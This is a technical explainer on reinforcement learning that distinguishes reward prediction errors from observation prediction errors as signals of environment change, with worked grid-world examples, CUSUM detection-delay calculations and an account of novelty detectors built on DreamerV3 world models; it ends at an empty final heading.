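# Reward prediction error and observation prediction error as separate signals of environment change

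## What an agent predicts and what can change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse floor or a simulated robot body. Many recent agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, so that they can simulate plans before acting. At each step, a world model usually predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. If the rules of the environment change, either prediction can become wrong while the other stays accurate, and knowing which one is wrong can help identify what changed.

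### States, observations and rewards

An agent moves through a grid of cells, 25 long and 4 wide, with an exit at each end. At each step it moves up, down, left or right. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the cell it stands in. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. For example, a step left leads to the cell on the left, unless there is a wall. The *reward function* is a second rule, which gives a number for each state and action. A step into exit A earns 4, a step into exit B earns 2, and every other step earns 0. Either exit ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

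The *observation* is what reaches the agent's sensors, and it can contain less information than the state. An overhead camera shows the whole grid, but a camera on the agent shows only a few cells that look like many others, so the agent has to work out where it is from what it saw earlier.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes these rules with two labels, e for the environment and g for the task. The next state follows p(s′ | s, a, e), the observation follows p(o | s, e), and the reward is r_g(s, a). Only the reward carries the label g. Zhu accordingly leaves the task out of the data for training a dynamics model, on the assumption that it has no direct effect on the dynamics once the action is given. (A task description may still be worth including if it happens to carry information about the environment.)

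Other authors fold the rules for state and reward into one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, use the joint probability of next state and reward, p(s′, r | s, a). The split survives inside it, since

p(s′, r | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′).

A pure reward change leaves dynamics and observations as they were, so it alters only the second factor. The joint notation makes it easy to speak of "a change in the environment" without specifying which factor changed.

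An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a good policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Most agents give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onward. With γ = 0.97, a cell ten steps from exit A has a value of 4 × 0.97⁹, or about 3.04, even though the next step from it earns nothing.

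### Two forecasts and their errors

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a basic world model as one that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Real systems add to these components or omit some. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the agent Dreamer, which also predicts whether the episode will continue and works with a compressed code of the observation, called the latent state. The model in *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) learns only from observations and actions. It plans by comparing its predicted outcome with an image of the goal, so it makes no reward prediction that could be wrong.

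Each forecast has its own error:

observation error = ‖o − ô‖²

reward residual = r − r̂

Here o is the observation received and ô is the predicted observation. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared pixel differences. The term "observation error" also covers mismatches between latent states. In the second line, r is the reward received and r̂ is the predicted immediate reward. The residual keeps its sign, so it is negative when the reward is lower than predicted.

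In the simplest world models, tables with one entry for each state and action, these mismatches are what drives learning. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, update such a table after every step by

r̂(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) + α (r − r̂(s, a))

p̂(· | s, a) ← p̂(· | s, a) + α (⟨s′⟩ − p̂(· | s, a))

where α is the learning rate and ⟨s′⟩ is a list with a 1 at the state that actually came next and a 0 everywhere else. The bracket in the first line is the reward residual. The bracket in the second is an observation error, for an agent that sees its state directly. The two lines share no estimates, so a surprise about reward leaves the forecast of the next state exactly as it was. A neural network that uses the same internal code for both forecasts keeps them less cleanly apart.

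The separation weakens over longer imagined paths for another reason. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the error of a reward forecast along such a path into the reward model's own one-step error and the error from feeding it an imagined state that has drifted from the true one. The residual defined above mostly avoids this second error because the agent computes it one step at a time from real experience.

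### The reward residual and the TD error

Another quantity looks so much like the reward residual that the two often go by the same name. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. It measures whether the agent's long-run prospects turned out better or worse than expected, and many learning algorithms use it to correct V. The reward residual concerns a single payment. Suppose that all of the agent's forecasts are perfect and that, ten steps from exit A, it blunders one cell in the wrong direction:

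- reward residual: 0 − 0 = 0
- value: 3.04 before the step, 2.95 after it
- TD error: 0 + 0.97 × 2.95 − 3.04 = −0.18

The environment has not changed, and the reward was what the model predicted. The TD error is still negative because the misstep wasted time.

Conversely, the reward forecast can be wrong while the TD error is zero. Suppose exit A has begun to pay 1, and the agent has already lowered its value for the last cell before A to 1 but still forecasts a reward of 4. The residual is then 1 − 4 = −3, while the TD error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, since no reward can follow the end of an episode. This can happen whenever an agent learns values and reward forecasts separately. In Dreamer, for example, part of the world model predicts the reward, and a separate network, the critic, predicts the value.

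Neuroscientists who write "reward prediction error" usually mean the TD error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, define the term as the difference between expected and experienced value, and value includes future rewards as well as the present one. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, call the brief bursts of dopamine neurons the temporal-difference form of reward prediction error. As part of their evidence, they cite the response of dopamine neurons in trained animals to a cue, such as an odour, that announces a later reward. A reward residual would not show this response, because no reward was due at the cue and none arrived, so the residual is zero. The TD error is positive because the cue raises the reward the animal expects.

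In machine learning, "reward prediction error" may instead mean the error of a learned reward model, as it does in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*. The neuroscience review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* gives the usual plain definition, the difference between received and predicted rewards, which fits either meaning.

### Four kinds of change

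Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, list eight things that can change for an agent, from the reward and the dynamics to the quality of the demonstrations it learned from. According to an earlier review, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most research has dealt with changes in reward and dynamics, and less has dealt with changes in what the agent observes. Four kinds of change are enough to address the question of which forecast fails.

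A change of appearance alters only what the agent sees. For example, somebody might repaint the walls of the grid, or dust might settle on a robot's lens. The best route stays the same, provided the agent can still tell where it is.

A change in dynamics alters where actions lead. For example, when the floor ices over, one step carries the agent two cells instead of one. Run and Ding classify changes in the meaning of actions separately, such as when pushing a joystick left starts moving the agent right. These can also be counted as changes in dynamics, because the same action in the same state now leads somewhere new.

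A change in the reward function alters what an outcome is worth. For example, a courier firm might switch from paying its delivery robots' operator by the parcel to paying by the kilogram, while the streets and parcels stay the same.

The last kind is a change in the rules for ending an episode. For example, a game might halve its time limit, or exit A might stop ending the run, so that the agent can collect the reward of 4 there and walk on to B for another 2. Each step may still give the reward the agent predicted, even though the best plan has changed. Such a change contradicts the part of Dreamer's world model that predicts whether the episode continues.

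Theorists have measured changes in an environment's reward function and transition probabilities both separately and together. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two budgets, one for the total change in the reward function from episode to episode and one for the total change in the transition probabilities. Run and Ding give an example of a budget that adds the two together. A single total is convenient for stating how hard a problem is, but it can be the same for an environment where only the reward function changes and one where only the transition probabilities change.

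### Two exits and a new price

Now suppose the reward at exit A suddenly drops from 4 to 1, while the reward at exit B stays at 2. Nothing at the exits shows the rewards, and the agent isn't told of the change. The cells look the same, every step leads where it led before, and both exits still end the episode, so the change causes no errors in a model that predicts only observations.

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built this example, in *The LoCA Regret*, to test whether an agent can adjust its whole policy to a local change. (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation.) Only the reward for a step into A changes, but the consequences reach almost everywhere. For a cell ten steps from A and fourteen from B, the route to A initially has a value of 3.04 and the route to B has a value of 2 × 0.97¹³, about 1.35. After the change, the route to A has a value of only 0.76 and the route to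 B is still at 1.35, so the agent should head for B instead.

The discount factor determines how many cells have a different best exit after the change. Van Seijen and colleagues use γ = 0.97 for their 25 by 4 grid, which makes an exit with double the reward worth up to 22 extra steps. Exit A gives twice B's reward before the change, and B gives twice A's after it. Hardly any cell in a grid of that length is more than 22 steps closer to one exit than to the other, so the best exit from nearly every cell is A before the change and B after it. At γ = 0.5, double the reward would make up for only one extra step, and the agent would head for the nearer exit from most cells both before and after the change. This is why van Seijen and colleagues ask for a discount factor close to 1.

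Wan and colleagues' version of the set-up also has a one-way passage near A. An agent that has gone through it can finish only at A, whatever the reward there, so the best route from those few cells stays the same. They write that the two reward functions "only differ locally", yet the best policy changes for almost all states.

### Change points, delays and false alarms

The change point is the moment the rules switch. An agent that is not told about it has to infer it from experience, and any method of doing so can be late or wrong.

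The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. If A cuts its price at step 10,000 and the agent concludes at step 10,060 that something has changed, the delay is 60 steps. During the delay, each episode that ends at A earns 1, while walking to B would have earned 2. Part of the delay doesn't depend on how good the detector is, because the agent has to reach exit A before it can observe any evidence of the change. In this example it gets there soon because its old policy leads to A. If B had raised its price to 10 instead, an agent that always left by A might never have detected the change.

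A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Rewards and observations are often noisy, so a run of bad luck can look like a change in the environment. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, define the false alarm rate as the inverse of the average time to the first alarm in an environment that never changes. If the first alarm comes after 50,000 steps on average, the rate is one in 50,000. A more sensitive detector detects real changes sooner but raises this rate. Alegre and colleagues therefore set a maximum false alarm rate and look for the shortest possible delay within that limit, measured at the least favourable change point.

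## Why a model of observations alone cannot detect a change in reward

An agent that monitors only its observations cannot detect the price cut at exit A, however accurate its model is and however long it watches. The cut does not change the probability of any sequence of observations, so the observations contain no evidence of it. The short proof of this rests on assumptions that sometimes fail in practice, and when they do, observations can reveal a reward change.

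### The same observations with or without the price cut

Compare two versions of the grid. In one, exit A cuts its reward at step 10,000. In the other, it never does. Let h_t stand for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, leaving out the rewards. At each step the agent picks an action with probability π(a_t | h_t), where π is its policy, and the environment returns the next observation with probability p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t). The probability of a whole history of n steps is the product of all these factors:

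P(h_n) = p(o₀) × ∏ π(a_t | h_t) × p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), for t = 0 to n − 1.

The price cut is a pure reward change, so p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) is the same in both versions of the grid. If the policy ignores reward, π is the same too. The reward function appears nowhere else in the product. Every history therefore has the same probability in both versions, and the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data than the other, is

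P_cut(h_n) / P_no cut(h_n) = 1.

A detector is a rule that maps a history to an alarm or silence. Every history has the same probability in both versions, so an alarm does too. If a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of 10,000-step stretches without a change, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of the stretches with a price cut. Making it sensitive enough to raise an alarm in half of the stretches with a cut would also make it raise a false alarm in half of the stretches without one.

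*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) makes the same argument about another hidden change, a weakened motor that a robot doesn't use in its current task. It calls the problem "an information-theoretic failure of passive detection, not merely a low-power statistical test". More data would improve a low-power test, but no amount of data from this task would reveal the weakened motor.

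The proof assumes only that the agent's actions after the change do not depend on the rewards it receives after the change, so the policy may have been learned from earlier rewards. The proof also assumes that the world model learns from observations and actions alone. Dreamer does not meet this second assumption, because reward errors help train the same latent code that the observation forecast uses. A price cut could therefore gradually alter that code, and the latent observation errors with it.

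### Splitting the evidence

An agent that also records its rewards has more to work with. Write p₀ for the probabilities before the change and p₁ for those after it. For simplicity, let the agent see its state directly. One step then gives a next state s′ and a reward r, and the evidence in that step is the log-likelihood ratio

L = log [p₁(s′, r | s, a) / p₀(s′, r | s, a)].

A positive L favours the new rules and a negative L favours the old ones. Because the joint probability is the product of a next-state factor and a reward factor, its logarithm is a sum:

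L = log [p₁(s′ | s, a) / p₀(s′ | s, a)] + log [p₁(r | s, a, s′) / p₀(r | s, a, s′)].

The average of L under the new rules is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the old rules to the new. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Averaging both sides gives

KL(next state and reward) = KL(next state) + KL(reward),

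where the reward term is itself an average over the next states that occur under the new rules. A pure reward change makes the next-state term zero and puts all the evidence in the reward term. Alegre and colleagues use the joint ratio, so both terms count in their detector, MBCD. A detector that models only the next state drops the reward term, which in this case is everything.

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, build their tests from next-state probabilities alone. They argue that states and actions are more informative than rewards, and that rewards are worth including only when the reward function changes and the dynamics do not. The sum above doesn't support limiting rewards to that case. If both change, the reward term is still positive wherever the agent meets the new rewards, and adding it can only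 speed up detection. Their other reason for leaving it out is that the algebra is simpler, but without it the tests cannot detect a change in the reward function alone.

### CUSUM and its delay

A single step rarely settles whether the rules have changed, so a detector has to add up evidence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total W that starts at zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + L_t).

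The detector raises an alarm when the running total W exceeds a threshold. L is negative on average before the change, so W keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. Without the reset at zero, W would become very negative during a long period without change and would have to climb back up before the detector could respond.

Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate. Gary Lorden showed that a threshold of |log α| keeps the rate at or below α. When α is very small, the delay is then approximately

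delay ≈ |log α| / KL.

*Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives the intuition that, after the change, the total most likely rises along a straight line, so the detection delay is close to the threshold divided by the slope. When the total is a sum of log-likelihood ratios, the slope is the KL divergence.

No other test can do much better. According to *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), Lorden proved in 1971 that this ratio is a lower bound on the worst-case delay in the limit of rare false alarms, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay. Tze Leung Lai later extended the theory to observations that depend on earlier ones, as an agent's do.

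When only the reward changes, the KL divergence between the observation distributions before and after the change is zero, so the formula for an observation-only test divides by zero. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, excludes this case by assuming that the KL divergence is greater than zero. If the detector compared the true observation probabilities before and after, L would be zero at every step, so W would never move and no alarm would sound. A practical detector looks for some other change, such as a slippery floor. After the price cut, its W rises and falls as it did before, and occasionally crosses the threshold by chance.

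### How long the price cut takes to detect

Suppose each reward carries random noise that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A step into exit A used to earn 4 on average and now earns 1. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance:

KL = (4 − 1)² / (2 × 1²) = 4.5 nats per visit to A.

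The reward distribution is unchanged at the other steps, so they contribute no evidence of the change. With α = 0.001, the threshold is |log 0.001| = 6.9, and the delay is 6.9 / 4.5, or about 1.5 visits. If the agent reaches A every 20 steps, the delay is about 31 steps. α bounds the false alarm rate per visit, so the detector averages at most one false alarm per 1,000 visits, or 20,000 steps.

For these two distributions, the log-likelihood ratio is L = 7.5 − 3r, so any reward r below 2.5 is evidence of the cut. If the agent receives 1.3 on the first visit after the cut and 0.8 on the next, these rewards add 3.6 and 5.1 to the total. The total is then 8.7, which is above the threshold, so the alarm sounds.

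An observation-only test that raises one false alarm per 1,000 steps would take 1,000 steps on average to raise an alarm after the reward is cut from 4, just as it would if the reward had not changed.

More noise makes the reward test slower. With a standard deviation of 3, each visit gives only 0.5 nats and the delay grows to about 14 visits, or 276 steps. Without noise, a reward of 1 is impossible under the old rules, so a single visit is enough to detect the change. Making the false alarm rate α ten times lower adds only half a visit, because the delay depends on α only through its logarithm.

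The figure of 1.5 visits is a little optimistic. The formula is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate only as α approaches zero, and it ignores the overshoot, the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold when the alarm sounds. *Quickest Change Detection* includes this warning for a closely related test. Lorden also found a limit on the overshoot, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, sets out. Applied to CUSUM, it gives

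delay ≤ |log α| / KL + E[(L⁺)²] / KL²,

where L⁺ is L when L is positive and zero otherwise, and E is the average after the change. For exit A the extra term is about 1.4, which caps the average delay at about 3 visits. A direct calculation puts it at about 2.2 visits, or 44 steps. With much higher thresholds the difference hardly matters. Alegre and colleagues use a threshold of 100 in their experiments, which here would mean a delay of about 22 visits, and an error of one visit is then small.

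The calculation also assumes that the detector knows the new price in advance. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, use a version of CUSUM that doesn't need to. It estimates the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the rewards before the change, and for a fall in reward it updates

W_n = min(0, W_{n−1} + R_n − μ₀ + ησ₀),

where R_n is the latest reward and η sets how large a fall the detector should tolerate. The total moves downward when rewards fall by more than that, and the alarm sounds when it is far enough below zero. The test needs no model of the environment, but it runs on the raw rewards from all steps together. In the two-exit example, the average reward per step falls only from 0.2 to 0.05, while the standard deviation of the rewards is about 1.3. A tolerance of half a standard deviation would hide the cut completely. Comparing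 each reward with the forecast for that particular step avoids this dilution.

A positive KL divergence makes detection possible, but not necessarily easy. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) changed the reward function halfway through training and ran a statistical test on the total reward of each episode. The test raised an alarm in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes after the change. Running it on a short moving average of the rewards cut the delay to about 104 episodes but produced roughly 300 false alarms before the change. Their own method, which tests how much the smoothed rewards fluctuate, took about 251 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms.

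### When a reward change shows in the observations

Many video games display the score. If a game starts to give 10 points for a hit instead of 30, the displayed score differs from the one the world model predicted, and the observation error rises. The proof still holds because the change is not purely in the reward. The score is part of the observation, and the rule that updates it has changed too.

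Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that networks easily pick up this cue. They trained networks to predict reward from Atari screens, then blurred one part of the screen at a time to find which parts affected the prediction. In Seaquest, the prediction depended mostly on the score display, whose digits change in the same frame as the reward arrives. When they removed the score from the screen, the network's predictions became much noisier. In Breakout, the network relied on the position of the ball, because the displayed score updates one step late. That delay would matter little to a change detector, which could detect the wrong digits one step later.

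Whether the score appears in the model's input depends on how the programmers prepare the images. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), the preprocessing removes the score in most games, while the agent still receives the reward. Michaud and colleagues shrank the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the score stayed visible. But its digits cover only a small part of the 7,056 pixels, so an unexpected score might barely raise an error summed over the whole screen.

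The end of an episode can also reveal something about the reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that an artificial reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to get a high score in some Atari games, including Breakout. The experimenters therefore hid the end-of-episode signal from agents that were supposed to learn without reward. In many navigation tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches the target, so if the target moves, a model that predicts endings will be wrong at both the old location and the new one. Such a model cannot detect the price cut at A, because both exits still end the episode.

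Other agents' behaviour can also reveal a change in reward. If a second agent in the grid learns of the price cut and starts walking to B, the first agent's camera shows it turning right where it used to turn left, and the first agent's forecasts fail. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva note that, for any one agent, a change in its teammates' policies can act like a change in dynamics even though the environment itself is the same. In their task, a "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and a "listener" reads the message and moves. After the reward change, the pair earn reward for going to the landmark farthest from the original goal, so the speaker may have to learn new messages, which are part of what the listener observes. However, they monitored only rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the listener's observation errors would have risen. Such a clue also comes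 late, because another agent has to respond to the new rewards first.

The remaining exception is the agent's own behaviour. Most reinforcement learning agents keep learning, so their policy changes in response to reward. After enough visits to A that yield less reward than expected, the agent goes to B instead, and its camera shows B's end of the grid far more often. The factor π in the product for P(h_n) has changed, and a test that counts how often each view appears would detect this.

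A test of one-step forecasts would not detect the change in reward, or at least not for the right reason. The factor p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), which predicts the next observation once the action is known, is the same as before. A step to the right still leads one cell to the right, however often the agent now chooses it. The average observation error may still change, because the agent now visits different places and some are harder to predict than others. If the agent rarely went near B in the past, its model of that area may be poor, and the error will rise when the agent arrives. This rise does not reflect a change in dynamics, since it occurs only because the agent has already responded to the rewards by moving into an unfamiliar area.

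### What a reward monitor misses

Conversely, if the dynamics change but the reward function doesn't, the reward term of the KL divergence is zero and all the evidence of the change is in the next-state term.

Suppose ice forms in the middle of the grid, well away from both exits, so that one step there moves the agent two cells. Each step on the ice still earns a reward of 0, as predicted, and each exit gives the same reward as before, so the reward residual does not change. A monitor of total reward per unit of time might detect that episodes have become shorter, but a monitor of the reward residual can't.

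Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's second experiment comes close to this situation. They recoloured the landmarks from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, but kept the goal of reaching the landmark of the right colour. The average reward hardly changed. The test on raw episode rewards missed the change in two runs out of three and took about 4,200 episodes to detect it in the third. Their own method detected it after about 262 episodes, presumably because the old messages no longer worked well, which disturbed the rewards slightly. A model of the speaker's observations would have detected the change much more easily, since cyan had never appeared before.

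### Changes in places the agent never visits

Recording both signals still leaves one blind spot. Evidence of a change comes only from the states and actions where the rules have changed, so the evidence per step depends on how often the agent goes there:

KL per step = sum over all (s, a) of [share of steps spent at (s, a)] × KL(s, a).

For exit A this is 1/20 × 4.5, or 0.225 nats per step. If the agent visited A every 100 steps, the expected delay would be five times as long. If it never visited A, the sum would be zero, and the argument at the start of this section would apply to rewards as well as observations.

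Nguyen and Huynh call a change "dormant" when the current policy produces the same sequences with or without it. They prove, for changes in dynamics, that if the policy never reaches a state and action where the old and new rules differ, every statistic a passive observer could compute has the same average under both. The same reasoning applies to changes in reward that the policy never encounters. It doesn't need to assume that the policy ignores reward, because the agent never receives a reward that differs from before.

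Successful learning makes this worse because, as Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) point out in *DARLING*, a good learning algorithm chooses inferior actions less and less often and so collects less evidence about them. Their DARLING algorithm therefore runs probing episodes at regular intervals, in which it sets aside the learned policy and picks every action at random. It records the rewards and next states for each state and action, and uses these data only to detect changes. Random actions may still fail to reach distant states, and the theoretical guarantees hold only if the probes can reach wherever a change may occur.

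Better-targeted probes can help a lot. Nguyen and Huynh gave simulated robots a limited number of test movements, each designed to exercise one motor. On the HalfCheetah robot, their method detected 75% of the dormant faults, compared with 8.5% for random test movements. On the more complicated Humanoid robot, it detected only 16.5%.

Probing reduces reward, and Banerjee and colleagues were early to treat this as a trade-off. The policy that earns the most is often not the one that detects changes fastest. They proposed a strategy that balances the two aims with two thresholds, and in their simulations it earned more than a standard test with one threshold. Occasionally one policy is best for detection whatever the change. In the inventory problem that Chen and colleagues study, that policy is to keep the warehouse full at all times, because when stock runs out, the seller can't see how many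 more customers would have bought something.

In the two-exit grid, suppose that the reward at B rises from 2 to 10 while the reward at A stays at 4. With the same noise as before, one visit to B gives 32 nats on average, far above the alarm threshold of 6.9. If the agent happens to visit B once every 1,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of about 216 steps. But the agent can't detect the change before its first visit to B, which takes 1,000 steps on average if visits are random. Going to B on purpose would shorten the wait, but while B's reward is still 2, each trip earns at least 2 less than going to A.

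## How Dreamer-type agents measure observation surprise

Dreamer predicts rewards as well as observations, so it has the information to detect the price cut at exit A. But the usual measure of surprise in Dreamer-type agents leaves out the reward prediction and compares only the latent state the agent expected with the one it infers after the next image arrives. Two recent detectors use this comparison. They detect many changes in dynamics and appearance, but a change in reward alone doesn't affect either of them while the agent's networks stay fixed.

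### Inside the world model

The latent state has two parts. The recurrent state h_t is a list of numbers that summarises the history up to step t. The code z_t describes the current situation with a set of variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. The second version of Dreamer, DreamerV2, has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Hafner and colleagues build the third version, DreamerV3, from six parts:

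- recurrent network: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- encoder: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t)
- dynamics predictor: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- observation head: ô_t ~ p(ô_t | h_t, z_t)
- reward head: r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
- continuation head: ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and whatever stands after the bar is an input.

After the agent in the grid steps left, the recurrent network updates h from the old code and the action. The dynamics predictor then uses h alone to assign a probability to every possible code, and this distribution is the prior. When the camera image o_t arrives, the encoder combines it with h to produce a second distribution over codes, the posterior. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation for one implementation, describes the posterior as a correction of the prior. The three heads use h and a code drawn from the posterior to reconstruct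 the image, predict the reward and estimate the probability that the episode continues. When the agent plans in imagination, there are no images, so the codes come from the prior alone.

The reward r_t is not an input to any of the six parts. The encoder takes only h_t and o_t, and the recurrent network takes only its own last state, the last code and the last action. The reward serves as the right answer for the reward head during training. In Minecraft, for example, Hafner and colleagues' agent receives an image, counts of its items, a marker for the item it holds, and its levels of health, hunger and breath. It also earns a reward of 1 for each new item on the way to a diamond, but this number is not among the inputs. If the experimenters doubled the reward for the diamond, all of the inputs would stay the same. (A programmer could append the last reward to the observation, and it would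 then be an input like any other.)

### The training loss

Training adjusts all six parts together, on sequences from the replay buffer, to minimise the sum over time steps of

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(posterior) ‖ prior])

L_rep = max(1, KL[posterior ‖ sg(prior)])

The prediction loss L_pred is large when a head assigned a low probability to what happened. The other two terms contain the same KL divergence, but each applies sg ("stop gradient"), which holds the distribution in its brackets fixed during training. The dynamics loss L_dyn therefore pulls the prior toward the posterior, which improves the forecast. The representation loss L_rep pulls the posterior toward the prior, which makes the codes easier to forecast, and has a tenth of the weight.

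A model could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out nearly everything about the image. The floor of 1 nat guards against this. Once the KL is below 1 nat, training stops reducing it and concentrates on the prediction loss. The floor applies to the total KL over all the variables in the code, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies for its own Dreamer variants. A detector that uses the loss with this floor, instead of the KL itself, cannot detect a rise in the KL from 0.2 to 0.9.

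### The KL as a measure of surprise

The KL between posterior and prior measures how far the new image moved the agent's estimate of its situation. Statisticians call this Bayesian surprise. Suppose for simplicity that the code has a single variable, the agent's cell, with three possible values. Before a step to the left, the prior gives 98% to the next cell and 1% to each of the other two. On a dry floor the image confirms this, the posterior is the same as the prior, and the KL is zero. On ice the agent slides two cells, so the posterior gives 98% to a cell that had 1%:

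KL = 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.01) ≈ 4.4 nats.

If the prior had given the second cell a probability of zero, the KL would be infinite. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior. With 32 possible values, one variable can then add at most about 8 nats to the KL.

A positive KL does not by itself indicate a change. If a door in the grid randomly opens or stays shut with equal probability, the best possible prior assigns 50% to each outcome. The image then shows which one occurred, so the KL is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, every time the agent reaches the door. A detector therefore has to compare the KL with a normal level, which the two detectors below obtain in different ways.

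The KL can also miss errors that show up in the observation head's image reconstructions. *Reading the Room* (2026) compares DreamerV3 states that have about the same KL but different reconstruction quality. A linear classifier applied to the recurrent state distinguishes the two groups with a score of 0.72, so the recurrent state contains information about reconstruction quality that the KL does not.

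### A bound without a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, set out to detect changes without choosing an alarm threshold by hand. They argue that tuning a threshold requires some idea of what changes to expect, which an agent facing unforeseen changes does not have. Their method, which they call the KL bound, derives the normal level at each step from the world model itself. It asks the model for its code four times: with both history and image, with history alone, with the image alone, and with neither. To remove the history, they replace h_t with an empty recurrent state h₀. The estimate from history and image together is the posterior, and the method measures how far each of the others is from it:

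K_history = KL[p(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)]

K_image = KL[p(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h₀, o)]

K_neither = KL[p(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h₀)]

K_history is the ordinary surprise, the KL between posterior and prior. The detector stays silent as long as

K_history ≤ K_neither − K_image.

The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on having no information. In a familiar environment, the left side is small because the history gives a good forecast, and the right side is large because the image is informative. With invented figures, the test might be 2 ≤ 60 − 25, which is true. After a change, the forecast from history fails and the image may be hard to interpret, so the test might be 50 ≤ 60 − 40, which is false and triggers the alarm. If the image gives a worse estimate than no information, the right side is negative. The left side is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so this always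 triggers the alarm.

The bound is a heuristic. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that the KL divergence is not a true distance, since going from P to R by way of Q can give a smaller total than going directly, so the inequality can fail when nothing has changed. Alegre and colleagues could choose a maximum false alarm rate for their detector, but the KL bound has no threshold or other setting that trades false alarms against delay. It also tests each step separately, so weak evidence does not accumulate across steps as it does in CUSUM.

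Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in nine environments: a small grid world called DoorKey, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. They then changed the environments without training the agents further. The changes included doors that no longer open, reversed movement controls, invisible cars, longer limbs, noisy cameras and stiffer joints. For comparison, they ran RIQN, an older method in which several networks forecast each feature of the observation and a CUSUM test adds up the errors.

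The KL bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's ranged from 17% to 43% in the Atari games and was 52% in DoorKey, even though the experimenters had tuned its settings. The delays varied much more. The table gives some of them, along with the AUC, which measures how well the KL score separates changed from unchanged conditions. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

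| Change | Delay of KL bound (steps) | AUC of KL score | Delay of RIQN (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 | 2.87 |
| Kangaroo: player jumps to another floor | 9.9 | 0.787 | 166.3 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 |
| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.2 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 |

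The bound works best when the change is clearly visible. Stiffer joints alter the quadruped's movement only slightly from one image to the next, and in that case the KL score is no better than chance. RIQN's short detection delay on Cartpole is less impressive because its false positive rate there was as high as 68%.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested something close to a change of reward by disabling the goal in a small grid world. They counted a detection as correct if it concerned the agent's contact with the disabled goal. The KL bound's accuracy was only 0.49, and most of the early detections occurred because the agent saw the back of a door, a view its policy had rarely led to during training. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. However, disabling the goal is not purely a reward change, because it can also change what happens after the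 agent reaches the goal.

### The case for leaving reward out

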